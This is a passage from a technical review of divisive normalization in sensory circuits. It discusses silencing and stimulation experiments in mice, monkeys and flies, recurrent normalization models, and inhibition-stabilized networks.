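The equation also predicts that silencing could sometimes weaken the survivors. L appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so distant neurons excite a site as well as dividing its response. Their net effect is suppressive only when the site responds at more than p/q of its maximum. Suppose that ordinary activity works as the laser did, with a p/q of 0.4, a c50 of 20 percent and an exponent of 2. Silencing the distant neurons should then strengthen the response at contrasts above about 16 percent and weaken it at lower contrasts, where the site loses more excitation than suppression. At those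 lower contrasts, H is negative and the measured loss is larger than the silenced neurons' own contribution. At some sites the added spikes caused no excitation, so p was zero, and silencing should strengthen the response of these sites at any contrast.

The same laboratory then combined optogenetic stimulation with recordings from inside neurons in mouse visual cortex (Sato, Haider and colleagues, 2016, *An excitatory basis for divisive normalization in visual cortex*). They found that normalization resulted from a decrease in synaptic excitation, not from the increase in inhibition that researchers had traditionally assumed. This counts against both a sustained shunt and a joint rise in excitation and inhibition, at least for suppression that spreads across V1.

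Cortical neurons can suppress one another without a lasting increase in inhibition because they receive much of their excitation from each other. If a brief burst of inhibition makes a group fire less, each member loses some of the excitation that the others supplied. The inhibitory neurons lose excitation too, so inhibition can fall back to its starting level or even below it while the group remains suppressed. In a circuit like this, the divisor depends heavily on cortical spikes.

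V1 also receives feedback from areas further along the visual pathway. To test whether this feedback contributes to the divisor, Nassi, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2014) fitted a normalization model to recordings from monkey V1 with and without feedback from V2 and V3 (*Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization*).

### Masking that begins in the thalamus

The strongest evidence for a feedforward divisor comes from experiments with masks. In *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1* (2022), Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld tested whether masking persists when most of the cortex stops responding. They used the same index as Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean but reversed its sign, so negative values indicate suppression. The index averaged −0.44 for 1,426 neurons imaged in awake mice and −0.21 for the firing rates of 28 neurons in anaesthetized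 mice. Some neurons responded more strongly to the combined pattern than the sum of their responses to its parts.

In one experiment, mice viewed the mask grating for two minutes, and again for 5 seconds between trials. Such long exposure weakens responses in V1 but leaves those in the LGN largely intact. The average response of neurons that preferred the mask fell from 0.37 to 0.01, in units of relative fluorescence. The mask still suppressed other neurons, although it should have lost nearly all of this effect if the spikes of the mask-preferring neurons supplied the divisor. Before adaptation, the suppressed neurons responded at 0.31 to their preferred grating alone and at 0.09 when the mask was added. After adaptation, their response to the two gratings together was only 0.11. Their masking index did shrink, from −0.61 to −0.37, so cortical neurons may have contributed some of the suppression.

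The other experiment silenced V1 directly by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons. Barbera and colleagues measured the excitatory current entering 16 neurons in layer 4, where much of the thalamic input arrives. With the cortex silent, the remaining current came from the thalamus, and its index was −0.23, compared with −0.22 for the total current in the active cortex. In 11 of the 12 neurons with a clear masking effect, the mask changed the current in the same direction with and without cortical activity.

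These recordings isolated excitation, so they might not show a cortical divisor that worked through inhibition. But the average masking index for membrane potential, which reflects both excitation and inhibition, was −0.20, so there is little sign of an additional inhibitory effect.

The proposed explanation depends on two properties of LGN neurons. They cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, and their responses level off at high contrast. When two gratings overlap, their bright and dark bars reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. An LGN neuron at a point of reinforcement responds less than twice as strongly as it would to one grating because it is already close to its limit, while one at a point of cancellation may hardly respond. Barbera and colleagues recorded 15 units in the LGN and averaged each one's response over different alignments of the gratings. This average was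 typically 79 percent of the response to the first grating alone.

A V1 neuron with sharp orientation tuning combines LGN inputs from a row of positions, so the mask should suppress it however the mask is aligned with the stimulus. A weakly tuned neuron may depend on inputs that all lie near a point where the mask and stimulus reinforce each other, or near one where they cancel. Shifting the mask should then switch the neuron between enhancement and suppression. In the imaging data, 468 of 814 neurons changed their responses significantly when the mask shifted. A divisor that summed the activity of a large cortical pool would not predict these changes, because shifting the mask should barely change the total.

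This result supports the suspicion that estimates of H from paired gratings are too high. If the thalamus produces most of the suppression in mice, H for the median neuron would be close to zero rather than a third. The result does not undermine the experiments with distant stimulation, because they added spikes in another part of V1 instead of overlaying gratings. In mice, masking at a single location seems to begin mostly before the cortex, while suppression across V1 depends at least partly on cortical activity. The balance of sources for masking could differ in monkeys and cats.

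### A recurrent circuit that settles on the equation

A recurrent divisor faces a problem that a feedforward one avoids. Neurons in the circuit determine the divisor, and the divisor in turn changes their activity. Such a loop might oscillate or run out of control instead of settling. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, analyse a circuit from the same family as the V1 model of Heeger and Zemlianova. In its simplest form, with all input gains set to 1, each excitatory neuron has a partner that controls its feedback:

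τ_y dy_i/dt = −y_i + z_i + (1 − √a_i) y_i

τ_a da_i/dt = −a_i + σ² + Σ_j w_ij y_j² a_j

In the first equation, y_i is the excitatory neuron's membrane potential relative to threshold, and z_i is its drive. The neuron's firing rate is y_i² when y_i is positive. The inhibitory partner's potential is a_i. The last term is recurrent excitation, which the partner regulates. In the second equation, w_ij is the weight of neuron j in neuron i's normalization pool. The time constants τ_y and τ_a set how quickly the two potentials change.

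Once the circuit settles, both left-hand sides are zero. The first equation then gives √a_i y_i = z_i, and squaring it gives y_i² a_i = z_i². Putting this into the second equation gives

a_i = σ² + Σ_j w_ij z_j²

so the firing rate is

y_i² = z_i² / (σ² + Σ_j w_ij z_j²)

This is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2. The inhibitory neurons receive only the circuit's outputs, but multiplying by a_j undoes the division and recovers the original drives.

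If an experimenter silences neuron m, y_m becomes zero and its term drops out of every other neuron's divisor. The rescaling factor is the same as if neuron m were deleted from the pool sum. Replacing y_j² a_j with z_j² in the second equation would make the circuit feedforward, with the same settled responses in an intact brain. Silencing neuron m would then leave the other neurons' responses unchanged, because their divisor would still include neuron m's drive. Recordings of steady responses to gratings cannot distinguish these two circuits, however precise they are.

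The circuit also suggests how normalization could work through a loss of excitation. With a weak stimulus, a_i is small and the neuron feeds most of its response back to itself, which amplifies the response. A stronger stimulus raises a_i and reduces the feedback, and the weaker amplification normalizes the response. This broadly fits the intracellular finding of Sato and colleagues, though their experiment did not test this circuit.

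To see why the loop is stable, consider one excitatory neuron and its partner. A small disturbance changes over time as e^(λt), where λ solves

λ² + λ[(1 − wy²)/τ_a + √a/τ_y] + √a/(τ_y τ_a) = 0

The disturbance dies out if every solution has a negative real part, which happens when all the coefficients are positive. The only coefficient whose sign is in doubt contains 1 − wy². In the settled state, 1 − wy² equals σ²/(σ² + wz²), which cannot be negative. Rawat and colleagues prove the same result for any number of neurons and any choice of parameters, if each excitatory neuron feeds back only onto itself. If the neurons also excite each other, the proof covers only a circuit with one neuron of each type. Simulations suggest that larger circuits of this kind are also stable, but these circuits follow the normalization equation only approximately.

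Silencing a neuron in the self-feedback version leaves a smaller circuit of the same type, so the remaining neurons again have a stable state. The stability result is local, so it guarantees a return to that state after small disturbances but not after every large one. The remaining neurons may also overshoot. With equal time constants, σ² = 0.1 and wz² = 0.9, the two solutions are (−0.55 ± 0.84i)/τ, which describe an oscillation that quickly fades. H measured during that oscillation could differ from H measured after it ends.

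### Average normalization and its spread

Other models produce the suppression with networks of spiking neurons, where no single unit calculates the divisor. In *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026) simulated a higher visual area, V4 or MT, that receives signals from V1. The excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the model area are connected mainly to their neighbours. They presented the model with two small gratings at different places, first separately and then together.

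For each neuron, Song and colleagues divided the sum of its responses to each grating alone by its response to both gratings together. A ratio of 1 means the neuron adds its responses, and a ratio of 2 means it averages them. Most model neurons had ratios between 1 and 2, a range similar to that recorded in macaque V4 and MT.

They then compared this ratio with the same ratio for each current that a neuron received:

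| Current | Correlation with the firing-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Feedforward excitation from V1 | 0.19 |
| Recurrent excitation | 0.22 |
| Recurrent inhibition | −0.70 |

The negative correlation means that neurons with strong normalization received relatively more inhibition when both gratings appeared. So in the model, recurrent inhibition best explains why some neurons normalize more than others.

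It does not explain the typical amount of normalization. The distribution peaked at a ratio of about 1.5, which came mostly from the feedforward input. The model's V1 neurons fire at 5 spikes per second without a grating and at 10 on average with one. Each grating drives a separate V1 group, so the responses to the two gratings shown separately add up to (10 + 5) + (5 + 10), or 30. Showing both together gives 10 + 10, or 20. The ratio is 1.5 without any divisor because adding the separate responses counts the spontaneous firing twice.

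A ratio of 1.5 corresponds to 0.2 on the index of Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean, the value for macaque MT that implied an H of about 0.5. In the model, the same value could arise with no divisor for silencing to reduce. This is a good reason not to calculate H from the paired-stimulus index alone, though it doesn't prove that MT works this way.

### Survivors that take over a lost share

A recurrent circuit can also compensate for silencing without scaling every neuron by the same factor. In *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (2016), Barrett, Denève and Machens propose that neurons represent a signal jointly and that the remaining neurons compensate immediately when some are lost. Their network keeps excitation and inhibition tightly balanced. Each neuron's voltage roughly tracks the part of the signal that the neuron could represent but the population does not yet. When the neuron fires,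 its spike reduces this unrepresented part and inhibits other neurons that could have represented it. If the neuron is silenced, this inhibition stops and the others fire more. This compensation requires no learning and is as fast as the inhibition.

Take a simplified case with four neurons. Two represent movement to the right and two represent movement upwards, and each spike adds one unit to the estimate. To represent 8 units right and 6 units up, the rightward neurons fire 4 spikes each and the upward neurons fire 3 each. Now silence one rightward neuron:

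| After silencing | Rightward survivor | Each upward neuron | Estimate | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen divisor | 4 | 3 | 4 right, 6 up | 10 |
| Common divisor that keeps the total at 14 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 right, 8.4 up | 14 |
| Balanced network | 8 | 3 | 8 right, 6 up | 14 |

If the readout is total activity, H is 1 for both the common divisor and the balanced network. But the common divisor raises every surviving neuron's response by 40 percent, which leaves the estimated direction as wrong as with the divisor frozen. The balanced network corrects the estimate by doubling the response of the one neuron that can replace the missing signal, without changing the upward neurons.

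Recordings of individual surviving neurons could therefore distinguish the two explanations. A common divisor leaves the survivors' tuning unchanged, but in a balanced network, survivors with preferences similar to those of the silenced neurons respond more, and their tuning curves can shift towards the silenced neurons' preferences. Barrett, Denève and Machens argue that their theory explains changes in tuning after silencing in several systems, including V1. Normalization pools with unequal weights might produce similar changes, but they can only change the strength of responses that the survivors' inputs already drive.

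The compensation also has a sharp limit. If both rightward neurons in the example fall silent, the upward neurons cannot represent movement to the right, and firing faster would make the estimate worse. Barrett, Denève and Machens call this limit the recovery boundary and suggest that the symptoms of some diseases may first appear there. Beyond it, excitation and inhibition become unbalanced and the network no longer represents the signal. With a common divisor, by contrast, total activity can stay high even after every neuron that carried one part of the signal has fallen silent.

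It is unclear whether the cortex is balanced tightly enough for this. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex* describes the neocortex as loosely balanced, with recurrent and external inputs contributing comparably to neuronal activity. A loosely balanced network would probably compensate less precisely. The comparable contributions also suggest an intermediate k, although each input's share of the divisor may differ from its share of the total input.

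### How quickly the divisor falls

If the divisor is recurrent, it cannot fall until inhibitory or neighbouring neurons have registered that the silenced neurons have stopped firing. The burst at the start of a visual response gives some idea of how long this takes. Ernst, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic divisive normalization circuits explain and predict change detection in monkey area MT*, modelled the burst with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit:

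τ_e dA_e/dt = −A_e + m_e I/(A_i + σ)

τ_i dA_i/dt = −A_i + m_i I

Both units receive the input I. A_e is the firing rate of the MT neuron, and A_i is the inhibition that divides it. The constants m_e and m_i set the gains. If inhibition is slower than excitation, the firing rate rises sharply when the input increases, then falls as the inhibition builds up. Once both have settled, the response follows a standard normalization equation.

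Fits to 48 recordings from one monkey and 44 from another gave average time constants of 17 and 20 milliseconds for excitation, and 45 and 52 milliseconds for the divisive inhibition. The values varied widely between recordings, with a standard deviation for inhibition of 30 milliseconds in the first monkey and 25 in the second.

After a part is suddenly silenced, the divisor must fall and then the surviving neurons' firing must respond. If the divisor falls as fast as it rises, the average time constants imply that, for a small change, half of the rescaling takes place within about 50 to 60 milliseconds and nine-tenths within about 125 to 145.

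During the first few milliseconds, the silenced neurons are missing but the divisor has hardly changed. This is the closest a cortical experiment comes to the frozen divisor in a transformer. If the divisor is fully recurrent, the stimulus is strong (P = 9σ^n) and a tenth of the pool is silenced, the summed response should first drop by 10 percent and then recover until only about 1 percent is missing. If the divisor is feedforward, the drop should remain at 10 percent. The test would require silencing the neurons much faster than the divisor falls, because gradual silencing would blur the two phases.

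The fits to MT do not show which of these outcomes to expect, because a slow divisor is compatible with both feedforward and feedback circuits. Ernst and colleagues interpret the inhibition as feedback from neighbouring groups of neurons, but in their equations the input I drives it, and A_e does not appear in the second equation. Taken literally, the model is feedforward, so silencing the excitatory unit would leave the divisor unchanged.

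The mouse experiment with distant stimulation at least gives a timescale for suppression caused by cortical spikes. Sato and colleagues measured the effect of stimulation between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the laser pulse, when they expected the largest change. They tested for suppression in 50-millisecond intervals, rather than the 25 milliseconds they used for excitation, because suppression developed more slowly. This timescale is broadly consistent with the time constants in MT, although the species and the type of stimulation differ.

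Inhibition that incoming signals drive directly can act sooner. In the mouse hippocampus, it follows excitation within milliseconds, and the delay shortens as more excitatory inputs become active, so it cuts off stronger inputs earlier. Suppression that begins in the LGN adds no delay in V1 because the signals arrive already weakened. If a mask reduces even the first spikes of a cortical response, feedforward suppression is the more likely cause.

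### Contrast adaptation over seconds

Neurons can also become less responsive when a stimulus stays on for several seconds. This contrast adaptation somewhat resembles normalization because it lowers responses to a strong stimulus, but it develops far more slowly. Keller, Houlton and colleagues (2017) found in *Stimulus relevance modulates contrast adaptation in visual cortex* that V1 responses in anaesthetized mice declined during gratings that lasted up to 10 seconds. When the mice were awake, the activity of the same neurons increased instead.

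Whether adaptation returned depended on what the mice had learned. As they practised running through a virtual tunnel, their responses to a task-irrelevant grating began to adapt again. Another group saw the same sequence of images but received water at the end of each grating. Their responses did not adapt over the training sessions, and activity rose during the grating in the mice that learned to lick in anticipation of the water. A fixed normalization equation with the same drives and pool cannot produce these differences from identical images.

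Adaptation also depends on cortical activity, so it could confound silencing experiments. In another experiment on anaesthetized mice, Keller and colleagues silenced the visual cortex during the first 3.5 seconds of a 7-second grating. When the cortex became active again, its neurons responded about as strongly as if the grating had just appeared, and much more strongly than neurons that had been active throughout. The silenced neurons had not adapted, but an experimenter comparing the two conditions at that moment might mistake their stronger response for a release from division. Measuring within the first few hundred milliseconds of silencing would leave time for a recurrent divisor to fall but little time for adaptation to affect the result.

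## What recordings show when neurons or areas are silenced

If the divisor depends on the spikes of a normalization pool, silencing part of the pool should make the remaining neurons respond more strongly. Experimenters have recorded such increases in flies and monkeys, but only after removing cells that mainly suppressed the remaining neurons. Silencing a patch of mouse cortex made the excitatory neurons around it fire less, so the total loss was larger than the silenced neurons' own contribution.

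Both results are possible because an excitatory neuron's spikes can add to its neighbours' drive as well as to their divisor, as the mouse experiment with distant stimulation suggested. The normalization equation holds the remaining neurons' drive fixed, so it predicts only the effect of a smaller divisor. A fair test of the equation has to remove cells from the divisor without reducing that drive.

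### Removing a fly's antennae

The layout of the fruit fly's olfactory system makes such a test possible. Receptor neurons with the same odorant receptor all send their axons to one glomerulus, a small compartment of the antennal lobe, where they excite projection neurons, which pass the signal on. Each projection neuron gets its direct input from a single glomerulus, but inhibitory interneurons connect the lobe's roughly 50 glomeruli. About 90 percent of the receptor neurons are in the antennae. The rest are in a second organ, the maxillary palp, and supply glomeruli of their own. Cutting the antennal nerves therefore removes most of the pool but leaves the palp glomeruli with all of their direct input.

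Olsen and Wilson, in *Lateral presynaptic inhibition mediates gain control in an olfactory circuit* (2008), cut these nerves and recorded from projection neurons in two palp glomeruli, with 4 to 12 cells for each odour. Responses rose significantly for 18 of 20 odours in VM7 and for 13 of 20 in VC1. No response fell in either glomerulus.

Sealing the palps in epoxy, so that odours reached only the antennae, allowed the suppression to be measured on its own. The VM7 receptor neurons kept firing spontaneously, about 10 times a second, and odours at the antennae weakened the input that these spikes produced in the projection neurons. The more an odour made the antennal receptor neurons fire in total, the more it weakened this input. Total firing accounted for 73 percent of the variation in suppression among 14 odours, as expected if the divisor sums the pool's activity. After the surgery, VM7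 responses rose most for the odours that suppressed VM7 most.

Two of the odours, pentyl acetate and 4-methyl phenol, excite the VM7 receptor neurons about equally. In an intact fly, the VM7 projection neurons respond to them quite differently, because each odour recruits a different amount of suppression from the other glomeruli, which acts as the divisor. After the surgery, the projection neurons responded to both odours about equally.

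In the same paper, Olsen and Wilson explain why several earlier studies had missed the inhibition. Those studies silenced a projection neuron's own receptor neurons, then looked for input from other glomeruli and found only excitation. Olsen and Wilson got the same result when they removed the palps. Much of the inhibition acts on the receptor neurons' axon terminals, where it reduces how much transmitter they release, so it has no effect when the terminals are silent. To see the divisor change, an experimenter therefore has to keep the surviving neurons driven.

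Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive normalization in olfactory population codes*, later manipulated direct and lateral input independently and found normalization similar to that in the visual system. It is less clear which inhibitory cells are responsible. In fly larvae, *A circuit supporting concentration-invariant odor perception in Drosophila* reports interneurons that respond to the summed activity of two types of receptor neuron. But Strube-Bloss, Grabe and colleagues (2017), in *Calcium imaging revealed no modulatory effect on odor-evoked responses of the Drosophila antennal lobe*, blocked the output of two populations of inhibitory interneurons and saw no change in odour responses. Other interneurons may have supplied enough inhibition, or calcium imaging may have missed changes that electrodes would detect. Cutting the antennal nerves avoids the first problem because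 it removes most of the excitation to all the interneurons at once.

The stronger responses of the surviving glomeruli still hide very little of a loss this large. If the antennal glomeruli supplied 90 percent of the lobe's total output and the palp glomeruli doubled their responses after the surgery, H would be only 0.11.

### Cooling V2 and V3 in monkeys

The closest equivalent in cortex is to silence the areas that send feedback to V1. Nassi and colleagues did this in two awake macaques by pumping chilled methanol through cooling loops implanted next to V2 and V3. This cooled the surrounding cortex to below 20°C, which stopped visual responses in the parts of V2 and V3 that covered the same region of the visual field as the V1 recording site. The monkeys held their gaze while gratings of different sizes drifted across the receptive fields of 64 V1 units.

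V1 neurons usually respond best to a small grating that just fills the receptive field. A larger grating lowers the response, which is called surround suppression. In the normalization model, this happens because the pool collects activity from a wider area than the drive does. If V2 and V3 supply part of the pool, cooling them should raise responses to large gratings without changing responses to small ones.

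Cooling changed the overall response of 40 of the 64 units, and the average change was an increase. In the table, "small grating" means a grating of the size that produced a unit's strongest response.

| Grating | Spikes per second before cooling | During cooling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, high contrast | 54 | 59 | 1.09 |
| Large, high contrast | 12 | 19 | 1.58 |
| Small, low contrast | 32 | 37 | 1.16 |
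| Large, low contrast | 9.6 | 12 | 1.25 |

At high contrast, the rise was highly significant for large gratings but not significant for small ones (p = 0.06). Nassi and colleagues report a rise of 67 percent for large gratings, but their average rates give 58 percent.

They then fitted a normalization model with and without feedback:

R(x) = R₀ + k_D[w_D erf(x/2w_D)]² / (1 + k_N[w_N erf(x/2w_N)]²)

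Here x is the grating's diameter and R₀ is the spontaneous firing rate. The widths w_D and w_N describe the areas from which the drive and the pool collect their input, and k_D and k_N set the strengths of the drive and the pool. The error function, erf, rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so w_N erf(x/2w_N) is close to x/√π for small x, whatever the value of w_N, and close to w_N for large x. A narrower pool therefore lowers the divisor for large gratings but hardly changes it for small ones.

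The fits showed this change. During cooling at high contrast, w_N shrank from 1.96 to 1.72 degrees of visual angle, and none of the other three parameters changed consistently. When Nassi and colleagues forced w_N to stay the same in both conditions, the model explained 82 percent of the variance instead of 90. Fixing any one of the other parameters lowered that figure by only 3 or 4 percentage points.

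The narrower pool explains the pattern of the effect better than its size. With the typical fitted value of k_N, 12.9, the divisor for a very large grating falls from about 51 to about 39, which gives a rescaling factor of 1.29, not 1.58. The fitted k_N also tended to fall, although not significantly, and average parameters need not reproduce an average response. The analysis assumed normalization and did not try to rule out other models of surround suppression.

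A separate test on 36 units used gratings of varying contrast that stayed inside the receptive field. The maximum response was 52 spikes per second both with and without feedback, and the shape of the contrast curve did not change consistently. So V2 and V3 seem to supply a part of the divisor that only large stimuli engage. The saturation and masking effects used in the earlier estimates of H must depend mostly on other sources.

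Cooling V1 itself probably did not cause the rise. V1 neurons whose receptive fields lay outside the affected region showed no change, and the effect reversed in the 19 units that the experimenters could measure again after rewarming. V2 and V3 contribute no spikes of their own to a V1 recording, so their share of that readout is close to zero, and the experiment measures g but not a meaningful H.

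### Driving the inhibitory neurons

Other experiments change the inhibition directly. Researchers classify most inhibitory cortical neurons by the proteins they produce, and two large classes are parvalbumin (PV) cells and somatostatin (SOM) cells. *Somatostatin-Expressing Inhibitory Interneurons in Cortical Circuits* (Yavorska and Wehr, 2016) describes PV cells as the likely source of gain control. PV cells receive excitation from nearby neurons more or less indiscriminately and inhibit those neurons near their cell bodies. In mouse V1, neighbouring neurons prefer different orientations, so the PV cells that pool their input are broadly tuned, much as a normalization pool would be. Many SOM cells instead inhibit the dendrites of excitatory neurons. A third class, the VIP cells, mainly inhibits SOM cells, so their activity can release excitatory neurons from inhibition.

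For several years, researchers disagreed about whether PV and SOM cells divide their targets' responses or subtract from them. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second to its preferred orientation and 4 to its least preferred. Inhibition that divides might reduce these to 15 and 3, which leaves selectivity unchanged. Inhibition that subtracts 5 would give 15 and 0, which makes the neuron more selective. Most of the evidence linked PV cells with division, while SOM cells could subtract. However, the results also depended on how strongly and when the light drove the interneurons.

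Ingram, King and Crowder (2019), in *Divisive Inhibition Prevails During Simultaneous Optogenetic Activation of All Interneuron Subtypes*, activated every class of inhibitory neuron at once to see which effect would dominate. In anaesthetized mice, they measured the orientation tuning of 64 V1 neurons while driving all inhibitory cells and of 57 neurons while driving only PV cells. The recorded neurons were probably all excitatory. The light was weak enough to leave their tuning curves recognizable, and the median response to the preferred direction fell by 28 percent with all inhibitory cells driven and by 25 percent with only PV cells driven.

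They then tried to reproduce each neuron's curve under the light by either multiplying its normal curve by a constant or subtracting a constant from it. Multiplication fitted better for 61 of the 64 neurons and 53 of the 57. The subtractive fit got worse as the suppression got stronger. Ingram and colleagues had expected VIP cells to release some neurons from inhibition, but every neuron they analysed was suppressed. They suggest that SOM cells divided their targets' responses here because the light and the gratings overlapped for the full two seconds, and that SOM cells subtract when their activity lags behind that of their targets.

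Some of the apparent differences between the classes may also come from the mouse lines used. Yavorska and Wehr warn that one widely used line for targeting SOM cells also labels 6 to 10 percent of fast-spiking PV cells.

Ingram and colleagues show that cortical inhibition can divide, but orientation tuning is a weak test of the normalization equation. Suppose the light adds a constant, L, to the divisor σ^n + P, where P is the pool's contribution. A full-contrast grating drives the pool about equally at every orientation, so the light scales every response by the same factor, (σ^n + P)/(σ^n + P + L). This factor should change with contrast. An L that reduces the response to 75 percent of normal when P is 9σ^n would reduce it to 38 percent when P is σ^n. Measuring contrast curves under the light would test whether the interneurons contribute to a divisor of this form or scale their targets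 by a fixed factor.

### Silencing a patch of mouse cortex

The experiments described so far removed or added suppression but left the excitatory neurons' main inputs in place. Most silencing experiments in the cortex instead switch off the excitatory neurons in a patch of tissue. Because those neurons excite one another, this also removes some of their main input.

*Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* compares eight ways of silencing cortex with light in awake mice. Five excite inhibitory cells, and three suppress excitatory cells directly. The experimenters recorded from excitatory pyramidal neurons and from fast-spiking neurons, most of which are probably PV cells, at various distances from the light. Exciting inhibitory cells in genetically modified mice removed more than 80 percent of pyramidal spikes near the light at 0.5 to 1.5 milliwatts. Two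 light-driven pumps in the pyramidal neurons needed roughly ten times as much power. GtACR1, a light-gated chloride channel, needed the least power and had a similar effect at 0.1 milliwatts.

With all eight methods, the silencing spread beyond its target. Blue light fell to half its intensity 0.135 millimetres to the side of the beam's centre, but when a method removed 90 percent of the spikes at the centre, its effect usually fell to half only after more than a millimetre. GtACR1 reduced this distance to 0.8 millimetres, and injecting a virus so that only PV cells in a small spot responded to light reduced it to about 0.5. A mouse's brain is about 10 millimetres long, so even half a millimetre can include neurons that the experimenter did not mean to silence.

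The light reaches some inhibitory cells beyond its apparent edge, but this does not account for all of the spread. At 0.5 milliwatts, pyramidal neurons a millimetre from the beam fired less even though the fast-spiking neurons there were not activated. With the virus, fast-spiking neurons 400 micrometres away fired slightly less than normal, and pyramidal neurons were suppressed as far as 800 micrometres away. The loss of activity also took about 10 milliseconds to spread 2 millimetres from the centre.

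In the surrounding tissue, the firing of inhibitory and excitatory neurons fell roughly in proportion. If fast-spiking inhibitory cells carry the divisor, their lower firing means that it shrank after the silencing, as a recurrent divisor should. But the pyramidal neurons did not fire more, because they had lost more excitation than inhibition.

In one exception, pyramidal neurons around layer 4 fired more when weak light excited SOM cells. Yavorska and Wehr describe SOM cells in that layer that mainly inhibit PV cells rather than excitatory ones. Exciting these SOM cells would remove much of the PV inhibition without directly removing excitation, so the pyramidal neurons would fire more for the same reason as the projection neurons in the fly.

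These recordings compare firing during the light with baseline firing, not with the response to a strong stimulus. When drive is weak, the normalization equation predicts that division will weaken only slightly, so normalization could hide little of the loss in this experiment. But the equation predicts that the surviving neurons will fire less only if they lose drive.

### Inhibition-stabilized networks

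The usual explanation for the shared fall is that the cortex is an inhibition-stabilized network. In such a network, the excitatory neurons excite one another so strongly that their activity would run away if inhibition did not restrain it. A simple model shows what follows. Let E and I be the average firing of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and h_E and h_I the inputs they receive from elsewhere:

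E = h_E + aE − bI

I = h_I + cE − dI

The constants a and c give the strength of excitation onto excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and b and d the strength of inhibition onto the same two groups. If light adds a small amount δ to h_I, then once the network settles, the changes are

change in E = −bδ/Δ

change in I = (1 − a)δ/Δ

where Δ = (1 − a)(1 + d) + bc, which is positive in any stable network.

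E always falls. But if a is greater than 1, which is the condition for runaway excitation, I falls too, even though the light is exciting the inhibitory neurons. Theorists call this the paradoxical effect. For example, if a and b are 2, c is 3 and d is 1, adding 1 unit of input to the inhibitory neurons lowers E by 0.5 and I by 0.25. The excitatory neurons fire less, and the inhibitory neurons lose more excitation from them than they gain from the light.

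The eight-method comparison included a test for this effect in mice whose PV cells responded to orange light, which was shone on a region 2 millimetres wide. As the light intensity rose, average firing fell steadily in both the 82 pyramidal neurons and the 10 fast-spiking neurons recorded. Above 0.4 milliwatts per square millimetre, when most pyramidal activity had gone, the fast-spiking neurons began to fire more, because there was little excitation left to withdraw and the light's direct effect took over. The theory predicts this reversal, though the sample of fast-spiking neurons is small and the article doesn't explain the exact shape of the curves.

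Inhibition stabilization alone does not determine whether survivors rise or fall when some excitatory neurons are silent. Suppose that a fraction f of the excitatory neurons in the model stops firing and that all the neurons had been connected equally. Each survivor then loses the same share of its recurrent excitation, and the inhibitory neurons lose that share too. Solving the equations again gives a rescaling factor of

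g = (1 − L) / (1 − (1 − f)L)

where L = a − bc/(1 + d). L is the net effect of the excitatory neurons' firing on one another. It consists of their direct excitation, a, minus the inhibition that they cause through the inhibitory neurons.

In the table, a tenth of the excitatory neurons fall silent. Only c changes between rows; a, b and d stay at 2, 2 and 1, so every row describes an inhibition-stabilized network.

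| Excitation of inhibitory neurons (c) | Net effect (L) | g | Loss of summed response | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −4 | 1.09 | 2.2% | 0.78 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.05 | 5.3% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 18% | −0.82 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 36% | −2.6 |

When L is negative, H follows the same formula as in the normalization equation, with −L in place of P/σ^n. A network whose excitatory neurons mostly inhibit one another through intermediaries therefore hides a loss just as a divisor does. When L is positive, the surviving neurons' responses also fall, so the recording exaggerates the loss. With L at 0.8, silencing a tenth of the neurons reduces the summed response by more than a third.

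The model is linear and treats all neurons alike, so its numbers are only illustrative. In real cortex, L can differ between groups of neurons, and can be positive among strongly connected cells and negative between cells that are not strongly connected.

### Destroying a few touch neurons

In *Recurrent interactions in local cortical circuits*, Peron, Pancholi and colleagues (2020) modelled layer 2/3 of the mouse whisker cortex while mice used their whiskers to tell objects apart. Cortical neurons with similar receptive fields tend to form groups that are more strongly connected. In the model, recurrent excitation amplified sensory signals only within these groups, and losing a few members of a group weakened its response to the stimulus.

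To test this, they mapped which neurons responded to touch and then used a laser to destroy 10 to 20 of them, less than 5 percent of the neurons in the region. The responses of the remaining touch neurons fell markedly, but those of neurons that represented other things did not.

Responses fell most in the neurons most similar to the destroyed ones. If the destroyed cells had mattered mainly through a common divisor, all of their neighbours should have responded slightly more. The result is also inconsistent with the balanced network of Barrett, Denève and Machens, in which similar neurons compensate for a missing one. H would be negative for a readout that sums the touch neurons.

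This kind of amplification also occurs between areas. In mice, a second whisker area, vS2, enhances touch responses in the matching parts of the primary one, vS1. *Cortical circuitry mediating interareal touch signal amplification* tests whether vS1 also affects vS2 by destroying the small column of vS1 that represents a single whisker. In eight mice, with an average of 1,244 vS2 neurons imaged in each, touch responses in vS2 fell. Among neurons that preferred either the whisker whose column was destroyed or a spared one, responses to the first whisker fell significantly, but responses to the spared whisker did not.

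In the monkey experiment, feedback from V2 and V3 suppresses V1's responses to large gratings, whereas vS2 boosts touch responses in vS1. The experiments differ in species, sense and stimulus, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A large grating engages the surround, where suppression dominates, while the touch experiments involved neurons with matching whiskers, which are more likely to share excitation. The fall in vS2 may reflect the loss of input from vS1 as well as the loss of amplification.

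Neither of these experiments isolates the immediate effect of the damage. The damage was permanent and the experimenters imaged the surviving neurons afterwards, so slower adjustments could have added to the drop in firing or partly reversed it. Homeostatic adjustment is an unlikely cause of the drop, because it would normally push firing back up.

### Adding spikes instead of removing them

If silencing excitatory neurons shrinks the divisor, exciting them should enlarge it and suppress some of their neighbours. *Inferring neural circuit properties from optogenetic stimulation* (Avery, Nassi and Reynolds, 2018) analyses an experiment of this kind in the V1 of two awake macaques. Laser light excited neurons that carried a light-sensitive channel, all of them excitatory. Of 249 recorded units, 137 fired more during the light and 23 fired less.

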